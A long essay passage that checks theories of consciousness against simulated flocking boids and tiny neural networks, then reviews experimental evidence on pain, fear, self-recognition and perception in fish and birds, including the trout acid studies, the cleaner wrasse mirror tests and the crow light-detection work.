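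A boid has nothing to monitor, because its information about its neighbours is never wrong and it can't imagine a neighbour that isn't there. Vicsek particles are subject to noise, but no part of a particle checks for it.

**The attention schema.** The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of where its limbs are. In his view, people who say they have an ineffable inner experience are describing what this model contains. To meet his criterion, an agent needs a model that predicts the current state of its attention and helps to control it. Graziano expects that engineers could build such a model, and *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) notes that he calls his theory "a foundation for engineering artificial consciousness".

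A boid responds more strongly to near neighbours than to distant ones, which could be called a crude form of attention. But a fixed formula sets the strength of its responses, and the boid has no model of these strengths and can't change them.

**Agency and embodiment.** Butlin, Long and colleagues include two criteria that aren't tied to a single theory of consciousness. Agency means learning from feedback and choosing what to do in pursuit of goals, especially when those goals compete. Embodiment means modelling how one's actions change what one senses, and using that model to perceive or act. A boid has competing tendencies, but it always ranks them the same way, regardless of past results. When it turns left, its neighbours' positions relative to it change, but it doesn't predict the change.

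**Unlimited associative learning.** In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka proposed a criterion for animals. They wanted a capacity that would show that a line of animals had already evolved experience, and they chose a kind of open-ended learning.

A fish with this capacity could learn that food follows a blue striped disc, even if neither blue discs nor striped ones predict food on their own. It could learn this despite a pause between the disc and the food. It could then learn that a certain sound predicts the disc, and change its response if the disc began to predict a shock. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that an animal needs several capacities at once to learn like this, including binding features into one object, keeping information over time and assigning value to what it perceives. Most vertebrates can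 learn this way, according to Ginsburg and Jablonka, but a boid doesn't learn.

| Theory or proposal | Criterion | Three-rule boid |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Input processing that reuses its results | No: it receives finished positions |
| Recurrent processing | Organised scene | No: it has only a list of neighbours |
| Global workspace | Parallel modules | Barely: three rules work separately |
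| Global workspace | Limited shared space | No: the rules share a limit on turning, not information |
| Global workspace | Broadcast to all modules | No: no rule receives another's result |
| Global workspace | State-dependent attention | No: the same rules run in every frame |
| Higher-order monitoring | Telling reliable perception from noise | No: its information is always exact |
| Attention schema | Model of its own attention | No: a formula fixes each neighbour's influence |
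| Agency | Learning from feedback in pursuit of goals | No: its ranking of rules never changes |
| Embodiment | Model of how its actions change its input | No: it reacts to changes but doesn't predict them |
| Unlimited associative learning | Open-ended learning about new combinations | No: it can't learn even one association |

### Building up the boid

A programmer could easily change most of these answers. The boid would first need a simulated eye that sometimes misjudges distances.

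The boid's memory holds its last estimate of each neighbour's position, and the boid keeps steering by that estimate when the neighbour passes behind a pillar. Storing the estimate meets none of the criteria in the table, because they all concern what a system does with its information.

Adding feedback lets a boid meet more of the criteria. Suppose it combines 70 per cent of its previous estimate of a neighbour's distance with 30 per cent of the new reading. If the previous estimate was 2 metres and the new reading is 3, the new estimate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 metres. The boid's input processing now reuses its own results, as recurrent processing theory requires. If the boid also raises the weight of separation slightly after every near-collision, it learns from feedback in a small way. If it predicts how its next turn will shift its neighbours' positions, and subtracts that shift before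 deciding whether they have moved, it has a model of how its actions change its input.

To give the boid a shared workspace, the programmer adds modules that detect falcons, walls and food, and one slot that holds a single message. Each module gives its message an urgency score, and the message with the highest score fills the slot. If the falcon message scores 0.9, the wall message 0.4 and the food message 0.2, every module reads the falcon message before the next frame. The food module then stops searching, and the wall module starts searching for gaps to hide in, which raises its score from 0.4 to 0.7. The boid now has limited capacity, broadcast and, in a simple form, attention that depends on its current state.

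The last addition is a monitor that compares each reading from the eye with the stored estimate, labels any that differ by more than a metre as noise, and stops the steering rules from using them. This meets the main criterion from higher-order theory. A few more lines of code could add what is, on a generous reading, an attention schema: they would record which module holds the slot, predict which will win it next, and delay the change if a falcon is near.

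The boid still lacks an organised scene and open-ended learning. It has at least a rudimentary version of everything else in the table, and the program might be a few hundred lines long. Few people would think it began to feel anything when the programmer added the slot or the monitor.

### Networks of a few nerve cells

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) argue in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that, for each model of consciousness they discuss, somebody could build a tiny network that has the features the model links to consciousness but that nobody would want to call conscious.

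- Two nerve cells that send signals to each other form a recurrent system.
- Three interconnected cells can fire in synchrony, which some researchers have linked to consciousness.
- Seven cells are enough for a competition that settles into a stable state and supports learning: three inputs, three competitors and one that controls the network's vigilance.
- A thermostat, modelled as a sensor cell connected to an output cell, is a device that links perception with action.

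Herzog and colleagues argue that requiring complexity for consciousness would not rule out very small networks. They describe nine cells that score highly on a complexity measure that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. The cells form three groups of three, with only weak connections between the groups. Each cell's state consists of p binary digits, or bits, so it has 2ᵖ possible states. The three cells in a group settle the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25 and so on. With ten bits, each cell has 1,024 possible states, and the group agrees on all ten bits in 199.8 milliseconds. Adding more bits can increase the number of possible states without limit, while the total time stays below 200 milliseconds.

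Size alone doesn't help either. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion cells in a line, each connected only to its immediate neighbors, and see no obvious reason why this should produce consciousness if three such cells don't. Nor does adding cognition help, because a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people, presumably without feeling anything.

The argument works only against a claim that some feature is *sufficient* for experience. Herzog and colleagues accept that recurrence and complexity may well be necessary. The argument also assumes that the tiny networks feel nothing, which rests on intuition, as does the usual dismissal of Chalmers's thermostat. But even someone who doubts that assumption should accept that the experiments supporting a theory can't show that recurrence is enough by itself. They used human brains, in which recurrence occurs alongside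 everything else that some eighty billion nerve cells do.

### Doerig's tests and Shevlin's problem

Doerig and colleagues, including Herzog, later made the small-network argument one of four tests for theories of consciousness. A theory should explain why the same stimulus is sometimes conscious and sometimes not, as with the hidden arrow. It should give sensible results for very small networks and for very large ones, since a brain would contain billions of tiny conscious subjects if ten cells were enough for one. It should also identify which systems besides awake humans are conscious.

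The remaining test concerns recurrence. A network that runs the same step three times in a loop gives exactly the same answers as a one-way network with three copies of that step in a row. If only the looped network is conscious, no experiment that records just stimuli and responses could show this, which is a serious problem for the view that the physical loop matters. Butlin, Long and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting a one-way network as recurrent if its successive layers repeat the same operations. A defender of the physical loop could also reply that experimenters can look inside a brain.

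Recurrent processing theory does badly on the tests about loops and small networks. Workspace theory passes the test about loops but not the one about small networks, since two outlying cells and a small recurrent centre are enough to make a workspace. Doerig and colleagues add that the immune system could count as having one too. The result for higher-order theory depends on what counts as a "thought about a thought". If any computation about another computation counts, almost any two-stage program qualifies, but if the term means thought in the ordinary sense, the theory gives no way to identify one in a herring. Graziano's attention schema theory has a similar problem because it has no exact definition of modelling attention.

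Doerig and colleagues see a pattern here. A precise theory lets in tiny networks, while a vague one can't be applied beyond humans.

No machine or other animal has exactly the human arrangement, so applying a theory of consciousness to one means deciding which details matter. The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls this the specificity problem in *Non-human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021). For example, a human workspace serves speech, planning and memories of particular events, and it is unclear whether a workspace that serves only steering and feeding would still produce experience. Studies of people can't easily settle this, because human workspaces usually serve the other functions too.

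*The specificity problem* (2022), a post on the SelfAwarePatterns blog, summarises the four responses that Shevlin considers. A conservative requires nearly all the human details, which excludes most animals. A liberal accepts anything that fits the theory in its most general form. That would include networked computers that synchronise their clocks, since they share information globally in a very simple way. An incrementalist says experience comes in degrees, so the built-up boid might have a trace of it. Others hold that there is no fact about whether a theory built for humans applies to a bird.

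Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a reason to take the last response seriously. He argues that on one form of materialism, the concept of experience doesn't refer to a single property. Several properties might always occur together in fully conscious humans, but other animals might have only some of them. If our use of the word "experience" doesn't determine which property we mean, then for many animals there may be no definite answer to whether they have experiences. This is close to what Anthis and Tomasik think, though Birch reaches it by asking what our concept refers to.

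Shevlin prefers a two-stage approach. Researchers would first look for abilities that go with conscious perception in humans, such as learning across a time gap, quickly reversing a learned rule or combining information from different senses. If an animal showed these abilities, they would then examine its nervous system for what the theories describe. Shevlin's example is the lancelet, a small and very simple marine animal that most people don't think is conscious. Reynolds's boid would fail the first stage. The built-up boid might pass it if its programmer added the right kinds of learning, so the second stage would be needed to detect programs written to pass the first.

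### Which replies are principled

A theorist whose theory counts a two-cell network or a boid with added features as conscious has three main ways to respond. A principled response needs a reason beyond the wish to exclude tiny systems.

**A theorist can accept that tiny systems feel.** According to Herzog and colleagues, Lamme has credited small networks with an almost vanishing amount of consciousness. This view is principled, because it applies the theory consistently. But nobody can run the experiment with the hidden arrow on two nerve cells, which have no way to report seeing one arrow or two, so extending the theory to such a network goes well beyond the evidence for it. We also can't tell from a theory that requires only recurrence whether two conscious three-cell networks, once connected, would become one subject, stay two, or form several new ones.

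**A theory could add a condition about size or richness.** A minimum number of cells would be arbitrary. Nobody has given a reason why a million should be enough and a thousand too few, and the line of ten billion cells suggests that number isn't what matters. A richness condition can be justified if it explains something about experience. For example, Lau and the philosopher Matthias Michel require the monitor in higher-order theory to send its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. Their reason is that when something looks real to us, we find it hard not to believe in it, and the impression often persists even when we know that it is an illusion. The built-up boid's monitor only determines which readings the steering rules ignore, so it fails this condition.

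Ginsburg and Jablonka's condition is principled in the same way, because they chose open-ended learning for the capacities it seems to require. But Doerig and colleagues warn that an added condition may explain more than the original theory. If a workspace produces experience only in a system with beliefs, the beliefs may matter more than the workspace.

**The criteria count as evidence only in systems like us.** A pulse is a sign of life in a person, but a garden pump's pulse doesn't show that the pump is alive. The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* takes a similar view of the "global effect", a brain response that researchers use as a marker of consciousness in adults. It might not mean the same thing in infants, and finding it in an AI system would surely be little or no evidence of consciousness.

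This reply is principled if it comes with an account of which similarities matter and why. Without one, anyone could use it to exclude any system they liked. The evidence for the criteria comes from people, so it is reasonable to trust the criteria more when they are applied to a starling, which shares much of our evolutionary history, than to a program written with them in mind. Butlin, Long and colleagues accept that human evidence doesn't show how far one can relax a theory's conditions, but they argue that a system is a better candidate the closer its workings are to the human ones.

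Anyone who accepts both of these last two replies can say that the slot and monitor only slightly raise the chance that the built-up boid feels anything, because they do little of what the human versions do and little around them resembles a mind.

### What a failed criterion shows

If a theory is right that experience requires a workspace, then a boid without one feels nothing. The lack of a workspace is the strongest possible evidence against experience in a boid, but only if the theory is right.

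Suppose someone is 30 per cent confident in workspace theory and thinks that, if it is wrong, there is a 2 per cent chance that a boid feels something. Finding that the boid lacks a workspace then lowers the chance that it feels something only from 2 per cent to 1.4 per cent (0.7 × 0.02). With 95 per cent confidence in the theory, the chance would fall to 0.1 per cent. Someone who accepts Chalmers's suggestion that all information has a felt aspect would hardly change their mind, because that view doesn't require a workspace.

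Failing the criteria of several theories makes a boid less likely to be conscious, but this is weaker evidence than the number of failures suggests. Suppose someone divides 80 per cent of their confidence among five rival theories, and a boid fails them all. If they give the boid a 2 per cent chance of being conscious should none of the five be right, its overall chance drops to 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 per cent. But researchers built most of these theories from experiments on adults who could say what they saw. If generalising from those adults was a mistake, the theories could all be wrong about boids for the same reason.

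Failing a criterion is also weaker evidence that an agent lacks experience when the criterion was meant only as a sufficient condition. Ginsburg and Jablonka take open-ended learning to show that an animal has experience, but they don't claim that an individual without it has none. A person with severe brain damage might be unable to learn in this way and still be in pain.

A boid clearly fails to meet the criteria, as anyone can confirm by reading its program. A herring has no such program to read, and its brain has no layered cortex like ours. A researcher who finds no global workspace there may have shown only that herring lack the human kind.

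## Evidence of experience in individual fish and birds

Researchers have to use behavior and brain activity to infer whether a fish or bird feels anything. They have injected trout with acid, bred zebrafish that lack a hormone, and shown small reef fish photographs of their own faces. It is unclear which of the animals' responses count as signs of feeling, because rats with most of the brain removed, sleeping people and even plants can respond in some of the same ways.

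### Nociception and pain

Nociception is detecting and reacting to harmful stimuli, whereas pain is an unpleasant experience. Huxley's man with the severed spinal cord had nociception in his legs but felt no pain there.

Fish have nociception. Sneddon (2013), in *Do painful sensations and fear exist in fish?*, describes nerve endings in the heads of rainbow trout that respond to strong pressure, heat and acid, much as those of mammals do. Recordings from goldfish, salmon and trout show that the signals reach the midbrain and forebrain, where they produce different activity from a harmless touch. Critics had suggested that the signals get no further than the spinal cord and hindbrain. The recordings make pain in fish more plausible, though a forebrain might also process the signals without any feeling.

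Evidence that an animal has one kind of experience may be only weak evidence that it has another. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, point out that some people can't feel pain but see, hear and enjoy things normally, while others are blind but feel pain. A fish might therefore see its companions consciously but never suffer, or suffer without consciously seeing them.

### Acid in a trout's lips

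The modern debate about pain in fish began in 2003 with an experiment by Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle, summarised in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* (Elwood, 2021). The researchers injected the lips of one group of rainbow trout with acetic acid, a second with bee venom and a third with harmless salt water. They handled a fourth group without injecting it. All the trout breathed faster afterwards and stopped eating, but the acid and venom groups took longer to return to normal. Trout in these two groups also rocked from side to side on the gravel, and those injected with acid rubbed their lips against the gravel and the walls of the tank.

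In later experiments, trout injected with acid breathed faster for three to six hours. Morphine and the local anaesthetic lidocaine greatly reduced the rocking and rubbing. Another painkiller, buprenorphine, had no effect on trout.

Researchers also tested whether the acid distracted trout from other things. Trout usually avoid an unfamiliar object, but those injected with acid didn't unless they were also given morphine. In another experiment, with 24 trout, the water contained a substance that injured fish release from their skin. Trout normally flee and hide when they detect it, but those injected with acid did neither. Sneddon concludes that pain had taken priority over the threat of a predator.

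Another explanation is that acid makes trout sluggish, and sluggish fish also fail to hide. The morphine result shows that nociceptor signals cause the change, but it fits both explanations.

The effects vary between species. *Physiological and Behavioural Responses to Noxious Stimuli in the Atlantic Cod* reports that cod given the stronger of two doses of acid spent less time in their shelter. They never breathed faster than cod given salt water, but their breathing took 120 minutes to return to normal instead of 60. Elwood notes that the cod didn't rub their lips. Fruscella, Passantino and Kotzen (2026) write in *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* that the main group of bony fish has more than 26,000 species, so results from trout may not hold for herring.

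### A worse tank with a painkiller in it

Sneddon gave zebrafish a choice between two chambers. One had gravel, plants and a view of a live shoal through a transparent barrier, while the other was bare and brightly lit. Once a fish had chosen the furnished chamber six times in a row, she injected it with either acid or salt water.

Half of each group then chose again under the same conditions, and these fish still spent most of their time in the furnished chamber. For the other half, Sneddon added a painkiller to the water of the bare chamber. In this second half, fish injected with salt water stayed with the plants and the shoal, but fish injected with acid moved to the bare chamber. Sneddon calls this "compelling evidence" that the acid-injected fish were having a negative experience, since they gave up the plants and the shoal for relief.

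In her account of the experiment, she doesn't say how many fish she used. She listed the full paper as submitted in 2013, but Mason and Lavery still described the work as unpublished in 2022.

The design is good because the salt-water group shows that the drug itself didn't attract healthy fish. But a fish could end up in the bare chamber without wanting relief. Suppose zebrafish swim restlessly while their nociceptors fire and slow down when the firing stops. They would wander into both chambers and linger in the one with the drug, much as Braitenberg's cart stops in front of a lamp because light slows its motors. *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics* provides some evidence against this explanation, since it reports that zebrafish injected with a strong dose of acid became less active for an hour.

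A zebrafish might also have learned to associate the bare chamber with weaker signals from its nociceptors. This explanation is more sophisticated than saying the fish slowed down, but Mason and Lavery argue that animals can learn such associations without feeling anything.

### Responses that need no awareness

Mason and Lavery test each proposed sign of pain by asking whether subjects that presumably feel nothing can also show it. Their "S.P.U.D. subjects" are plants and single-celled organisms; spinal cords cut off from the brain; mammals and birds whose cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, has been removed; and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. Many of the signs reported in fish also occur in these subjects and so fail the test.

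| Response in fish | Similar response without apparent awareness |
|---|---|
| Trout rub their injected lips | Rats without a cerebrum lick and bite an injury |
| Morphine reduces the rubbing | Morphine weakens tail withdrawal in rats with a severed spinal cord |
| Fish avoid a place where they received a shock | Sleeping people learn that a signal predicts a shock |
| Fish get better at escaping a shock | A rat's severed spinal cord learns to hold a leg up to avoid shocks |

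Even a mimosa plant, which folds its leaves when touched, reacts less to a lit match after a spray of lidocaine. The mimosa is weak evidence about trout, because a plant has no nerves and must fold its leaves in a different way. The rat with a severed spinal cord is a more serious problem for those who believe that fish feel pain, because the lower part of its cord has the same kinds of nerve cell as an intact rat's and responds to the same drug.

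Mason and Lavery add that a long list of such signs is no better evidence than a short one. If each response is just as likely without feeling as with it, observing ten of them doesn't change the probability that the animal feels anything.

Mason and Lavery's argument assumes that the four kinds of subject feel nothing. Huxley made the same assumption about the severed spinal cord, and Lewes rejected it. Mason and Lavery admit that nobody can be certain, and find the experiments on animals without a cerebrum disturbing for that reason. But anyone who thinks a severed spinal cord might feel pain can hardly expect a trout's lip-rubbing to persuade a skeptic that the trout feels pain.

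How a response unfolds over time might be more informative than the response itself. Clifford Woolf found that rats without a cerebrum went back to grooming as soon as he removed a harmful stimulus, while intact rats kept licking the injury and avoided the experimenter. The trout's behaviour changed for hours, which looks more like the response of the intact rats. However, unlike a pinch, injected acid can't be taken away, and it may keep irritating the lips for much of that time.

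### Better candidates

Mason and Lavery suggest four kinds of ability that might be better evidence, though none is yet a proven test.

One ability that may require conscious sight is keeping visual information in mind for a short time. A person with blindsight who reaches for an object they can't consciously see opens their hand to the right width, but loses this ability if they have to wait two seconds after the object appears.

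Another is learning a new action because it brings a reward or prevents harm. A spinal cord can learn to adjust a leg movement that it already makes, but nobody has shown clearly that any of the four kinds of subject can learn an arbitrary new action. Some fish can learn such actions. Goldfish have learned to bump a lever for food, and Siamese fighting fish have learned to swim through hoops for a chance to display to a rival. In one experiment, goldfish learned to jump over a hurdle to change a pair of lights from a pattern that predicted a shock to one that didn't. If this kind of learning requires felt rewards and punishments, then these results show that some fish feel. Mason and Lavery propose investigating whether it does by testing whether people can learn new actions from rewards they aren't aware of.

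The third is reporting one's own state. Experimenters have trained rats to press one lever when they have an alcohol hangover and another when they don't. The rats also pressed the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour time shift resembling jet lag. Other rats learned to press a lever when a drug had made them anxious, and pressed it again when they met a cat. Both groups seem to have been responding to how these states felt, or at least to some internal feature the states shared. People who guess about stimuli they can't see are right perhaps 60 or 70 per cent of the time, so Mason and Lavery suggest requiring animals to be right 90 per cent of the time and letting them decline to answer. They describe no such experiment on fish.

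The last is an ability such as remembering particular past events or recognising oneself. Tests of such abilities usually involve sights, smells and places, so passing them would be better evidence of conscious perception than of pain.

Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021), in *Fishnition*, propose testing whether distraction stops an animal from learning that one event predicts another. In a well-known experiment, people watched a silent film while a tone repeatedly preceded a puff of air to the eye. Those who noticed the connection learned to blink at the tone, and those absorbed in the film did not. But insects and people in a vegetative state can also learn this sort of connection, so Droege and colleagues think that learning it is weak evidence of consciousness. An animal that learned it when undisturbed, but missed it while busy with another task, would show that it could direct its attention,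 which they regard as better evidence.

### The missing cortex

Some scientists think these behavioural experiments can't succeed, because fish don't have the right kind of brain. Key (2015), a neuroscientist, gives the best-known version of the argument:

1. What a piece of nervous tissue can do depends on its structure.
2. In humans, feeling pain requires the cerebral cortex, with its layers of cells, its local circuits and its connections between regions.
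3. Fish have no cortex and nothing else with that structure.
4. So fish can't feel pain.

The zoologist James Rose had made a similar argument in 2002. According to Key, Rose later added that pain and emotion are recent feelings that came with the cortex, not primitive ones that arose early in vertebrate history.

If step 2 of this argument holds for all animals, then the trout's rocking, rubbing and response to morphine show only nociception, however much they look like signs of pain. Steps 1 and 3 are hard to dispute as descriptions of brains. The argument is weakest where it generalises from humans to other animals, because something that pain requires in humans may not be required in other species.

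Fruscella and colleagues summarise a reply by Victoria Braithwaite and the philosopher Paula Droege, who argue that different structures can evolve to perform the same function, so the question is whether a fish's brain can do what the human cortex does. Braithwaite and Droege think this probably means amplifying some signals through attention and combining information from across the brain. Droege and colleagues suggest that the fish forebrain may combine information as the cortex does.

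The mammalian cortex has six layers. Mason and Lavery point out that reptiles have a cortex with only three, and that birds have no layered cortex at all. Anyone who thinks experience requires six layers must therefore deny it to crows and parrots as well as trout. Mason and Lavery also ask what to conclude about a brain with 95 or 80 per cent of the required property, since showing that the human arrangement is enough for experience doesn't show how much of it an animal needs.

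Key has an answer to this in a later proposal with Deborah Brown, which is to identify the sequence of operations that experience requires and then ask which animals have circuits that could carry it out. This would allow for a bird's brain that carried out the sequence with different circuits. It would also make the argument against experience in fish much less certain, because nobody yet knows what the sequence is. But the example of birds doesn't show that a trout's forebrain can carry it out.

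### Disputes over method

Rose also criticised the 2003 trout study, writing in *A critique of the paper* that it provided no "legitimate evidence" that trout can feel pain. In 2014, he and his colleagues argued that researchers repeatedly failed to distinguish nociception from pain, and that fish often behave normally and eat soon after surgery. They added that most bony fish lack C-fibre nociceptors, which are responsible for the worst pain in humans. According to Sneddon, trout do have some C fibres in the nerve that serves the face.

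Ben Diggles, another critic, complained of "a few dubious and disputed studies" on small numbers of animals and species. Elwood replies that his own 13 experiments averaged about 92 animals each, but those animals were crabs and prawns, so this doesn't address the complaint about fish. Rose and his colleagues also called some of the work "faith-based research". Elwood replies that a British research council with expert reviewers paid for the early trout studies. That is a fair answer to the insult, but a well-funded study's conclusions about fish can still be wrong.

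A survey of published research gives some support to the critics. For *A Kettle of Fish*, Lambert, Cornish and colleagues (2022) searched a large database for articles that attributed stress, fear, pain and similar states to fish. They found 349 articles, which yielded 470 results when they counted each state and species separately. In 460 of these, the scientists had assumed that fish have the state in question. They had tested for it in only ten, with eight positive results and two inconclusive. Lambert and colleagues describe their findings as abundant evidence that fish are sentient, but assuming that fish feel fear isn't evidence that they do. The team replies that scientists make the same assumptions about mammals, which is true, but fewer people doubt that mammals feel.

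### Fear that spreads through a shoal

Some experiments examine how fish in a shoal affect each other. An injured zebrafish releases an alarm substance, and other zebrafish that smell it dart about and then freeze. A fish that sees this reaction without smelling the substance may freeze too.

Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues, in *Oxytocin regulation of social transmission of fear in zebrafish*, tested whether the spread of fear between zebrafish depends on oxytocin, a hormone that affects how mammals respond to each other's emotions. They put a single fish in a tank next to a shoal, where it could see the shoal but not smell it, and added either alarm substance or plain water to the shoal's tank. Ordinary zebrafish froze more when the shoal was alarmed, but mutants that lacked oxytocin or either of its two receptors did not. When the researchers injected oxytocin into the mutants that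 couldn't make it, those fish began to freeze like ordinary zebrafish.

A fish could freeze by copying its neighbours, so Akinrinade and colleagues tried to rule this out with videos. Each fish saw two films of the same zebrafish side by side. In one, the filmed fish swam calmly, and in the other it had three bouts of darting and freezing. Ordinary fish and mutants turned towards the distressed swimmer to the same extent, so the mutants had noticed it too. Both screens then showed the filmed fish swimming calmly. Ordinary fish preferred to stay near the screen where it had been distressed, while the mutants preferred the other screen.

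The ordinary fish were therefore doing more than copying, since there was no longer any darting or freezing to copy and they moved closer in response to what they had seen earlier. Akinrinade and colleagues take this as a sign that zebrafish recognise emotion in others. A more cautious reading is that the fish remembered where something important had happened, and that oxytocin determines how they respond. In an Associated Press (2023) report on the study, the neuroscientist Hans Hofmann called oxytocin "a thermostat that determines what is socially salient", and the ecologist Carl Safina said that contagious fear is the most basic form of empathy and helps animals in groups stay alive.

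Freezing when the neighbours freeze is a local rule that a programmer could easily add to a boid. The experiments show that in zebrafish this rule works through a hormone that also affects the spread of fear in mice, and through brain regions that correspond to regions mammals use. This gives some reason to think that a simpler form of whatever happens in a frightened mouse also happens in a frightened zebrafish. But we can't infer from this whether the zebrafish feels afraid unless we already have some idea which parts of the mouse's fear are felt.

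### Cleaner wrasse and their reflections

Cleaner wrasse live on coral reefs and eat parasites off the skin of larger fish. According to *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, each wrasse has about 2,300 encounters a day with fish of more than 100 species. Cleaner wrasse are the only fish with a strong claim to have passed the mirror test. In this test, an experimenter marks an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches or scrapes the spot.

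In 2013 Sneddon wrote that fish had failed the mirror test, and suggested that they had never needed to recognise a reflection because they don't see one under water. Six years later, three of four cleaner wrasse passed. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* says that "generous interpretations" were necessary to count the wrasse's behaviour as self-inspection. Other critics suspected that the wrasse could feel the mark, which the experimenters had injected under the skin.

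Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, answered with new experiments. They injected a brown, parasite-like mark into the throats of 14 more wrasse. All 14 scraped their throats when they had a mirror, and none did without one. Six of them also received blue and green marks, which they ignored. The researchers injected the mark deeper in six other fish, at about 3 millimetres instead of less than 1. These fish scraped their throats with or without a mirror, which suggests that they could feel the deep mark but that the other fish couldn't feel the shallow one. None of the six wrasse tested scraped their throats when they saw another fish with a brown mark.

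In one result that fits less well, five of nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror scraped their throats within two hours, although less often than experienced fish. Kohda and colleagues expected skeptics to cite this against them, because these fish had had little time to work out what a mirror does.

The next study used photographs. In Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, ten wrasse attacked a photograph of themselves about 25 times in five minutes before they had experience of a mirror, roughly as often as they attacked a photograph of a stranger. After they passed the mirror test, the numbers changed:

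| Photograph | Average attacks in five minutes |
|---|---|
| Own face, own body | 1.4 |
| Own face, stranger's body | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | 19.0 |
| Stranger's face, stranger's body | 20.2 |

The wrasse were evidently responding to the face. Eight other fish then saw a photograph of themselves with a brown mark on the throat, and six of them scraped their own throats. None did so after seeing an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked one of a familiar fish. The numbers are small, though. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three of the six scraped only once.

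Mason and Lavery had already accepted the mirror results as strong evidence that wrasse have conscious vision and consciously sense their own movements, since an animal can recognise its reflection by noticing that it moves when the animal does. The photographs complicate this reasoning because a photograph doesn't move, so a wrasse that recognises itself in one must be using a stored image of its face. Kohda and colleagues suggest, but haven't shown, that the wrasse first learns which face is its own by comparing its movements with those of its reflection.

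Wrasse connect a picture of themselves with their own bodies and try to remove a mark from their throats. This is more impressive than a phone unlocking when a face matches its stored image, which nobody takes as evidence that the phone sees consciously. The behaviour makes it harder to regard wrasse as simple machines, but it doesn't show that the mark bothers them as an itch would bother us. To test for unpleasant feelings, Mason and Lavery propose using two marks, one of which has previously hurt the fish. Both would be harmless during the test, and researchers would observe whether the fish reacts differently when it sees each one on its own body.

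### What a crow reports seeing

For birds, the best evidence of conscious perception comes from two carrion crows. In *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (2020), Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert trained the crows to report whether they had seen a faint light on a screen. Some lights were so faint that the crows noticed them only some of the time.

In each trial, a light either appeared or didn't, and the crow then had to wait. After the wait, a coloured signal indicated whether the crow should move its head or keep still to report having seen a light. Because this rule varied between trials, the crow couldn't prepare its response during the wait and had to remember whether it had seen the light.

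The researchers recorded nerve cells in a part of the forebrain that birds use for decisions and planning. Just after the light appeared, the cells' activity mainly followed how bright it was. During the wait, it increasingly followed what the crow was about to report. The activity also differed for the same faint light depending on whether the crow noticed it. Monkeys show a similar pattern in the prefrontal cortex, but the crow's brain produces it without a layered cortex.

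Neural activity that tracks an animal's report doesn't by itself show experience. Suppose a detector reports a light whenever its reading exceeds 6. If the true brightness is 5 and random noise adds 1.5, the reading is 6.5 and the detector reports a light. If noise subtracts 0.5, the reading is 4.5 and it doesn't. The reading predicts the report better than the true brightness does, and this can happen in a device as simple as a smoke alarm.

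Unlike the detector, the crow has to keep the information for a while and be able to use it in either of two ways. People with blindsight find both difficult or impossible with stimuli they don't consciously see. Mason and Lavery find it "extremely plausible" that the task detects conscious perception, but want researchers to give people the same task and ask them what they saw.

### Starlings and uncertain lids

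Another kind of experiment aims to measure mood. Anxious or depressed people tend to expect the worst from ambiguous information, and in 2007 Melissa Bateson and Stephanie Matheson looked for the same tendency in captive starlings. The birds learned that dishes with white lids held a tasty mealworm and dishes with dark grey lids held one made bitter with quinine. The researchers then offered lids in shades between white and dark grey. The birds were less willing to open these ambiguous lids after losing the enrichments in their cages.

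In 2008 Matheson, Lucy Asher and Bateson found a similar effect using flashes of light instead of lids. Starlings learned that one flash length meant immediate food and another meant delayed food. After a flash of intermediate length, birds in larger, enriched cages were more likely to respond as if it meant immediate food.

These results show that living conditions affect how starlings judge uncertain prospects, which could matter a lot for their welfare. But the effect doesn't have to involve a felt mood, because a program could produce it by adjusting a single number. Suppose a starling opens a lid whenever the expected gain is above zero. A mid-grey lid has a 50 per cent chance of hiding a good worm, with a value of 1, and a 50 per cent chance of hiding a bitter one, with a value of −0.8. The expected gain is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.1, so the bird opens it. If poor conditions lower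 the value of a bitter worm to −1.2, the expected gain becomes −0.1 and the bird leaves the lid alone.

Honeybees show the effect too. In 2011 Bateson and other colleagues shook bees hard, as if a predator were attacking the hive, and found that they became less willing to respond to an ambiguous smell. That could mean bees have moods, or that the test detects something simpler. Some evidence from people supports the second possibility. Mason and Lavery describe an experiment in which thirsty people were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. People drank more, and rated the drink more highly, after the happy faces. So emotional information that people aren't aware of can affect how much they value something.

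Bird calls are also unreliable evidence of experience, since chicks without a cerebrum give what sound like contented calls when they are warm and distressed calls when they are cold.

### How confident researchers are

The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which a group of scientists and philosophers launched in April 2024, says there is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to birds and to mammals other than humans. Its claim about fish is weaker. It says there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates, including fish, and in many invertebrates, including insects. It adds that ignoring such a possibility in decisions that affect an animal is irresponsible.

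Others are more confident about fish. Sneddon, Schroeder and colleagues write in *Pain management in zebrafish* (2023) that fish meet the criteria for pain "beyond a reasonable doubt". In a 2026 review of fish farming, Fruscella and colleagues conclude that fish feel pain similarly to mammals. Their evidence includes the facts that painkillers work on fish and that fish brains make natural painkillers. But morphine also works on a rat's severed spinal cord, so these facts are better evidence of nociception than of pain.

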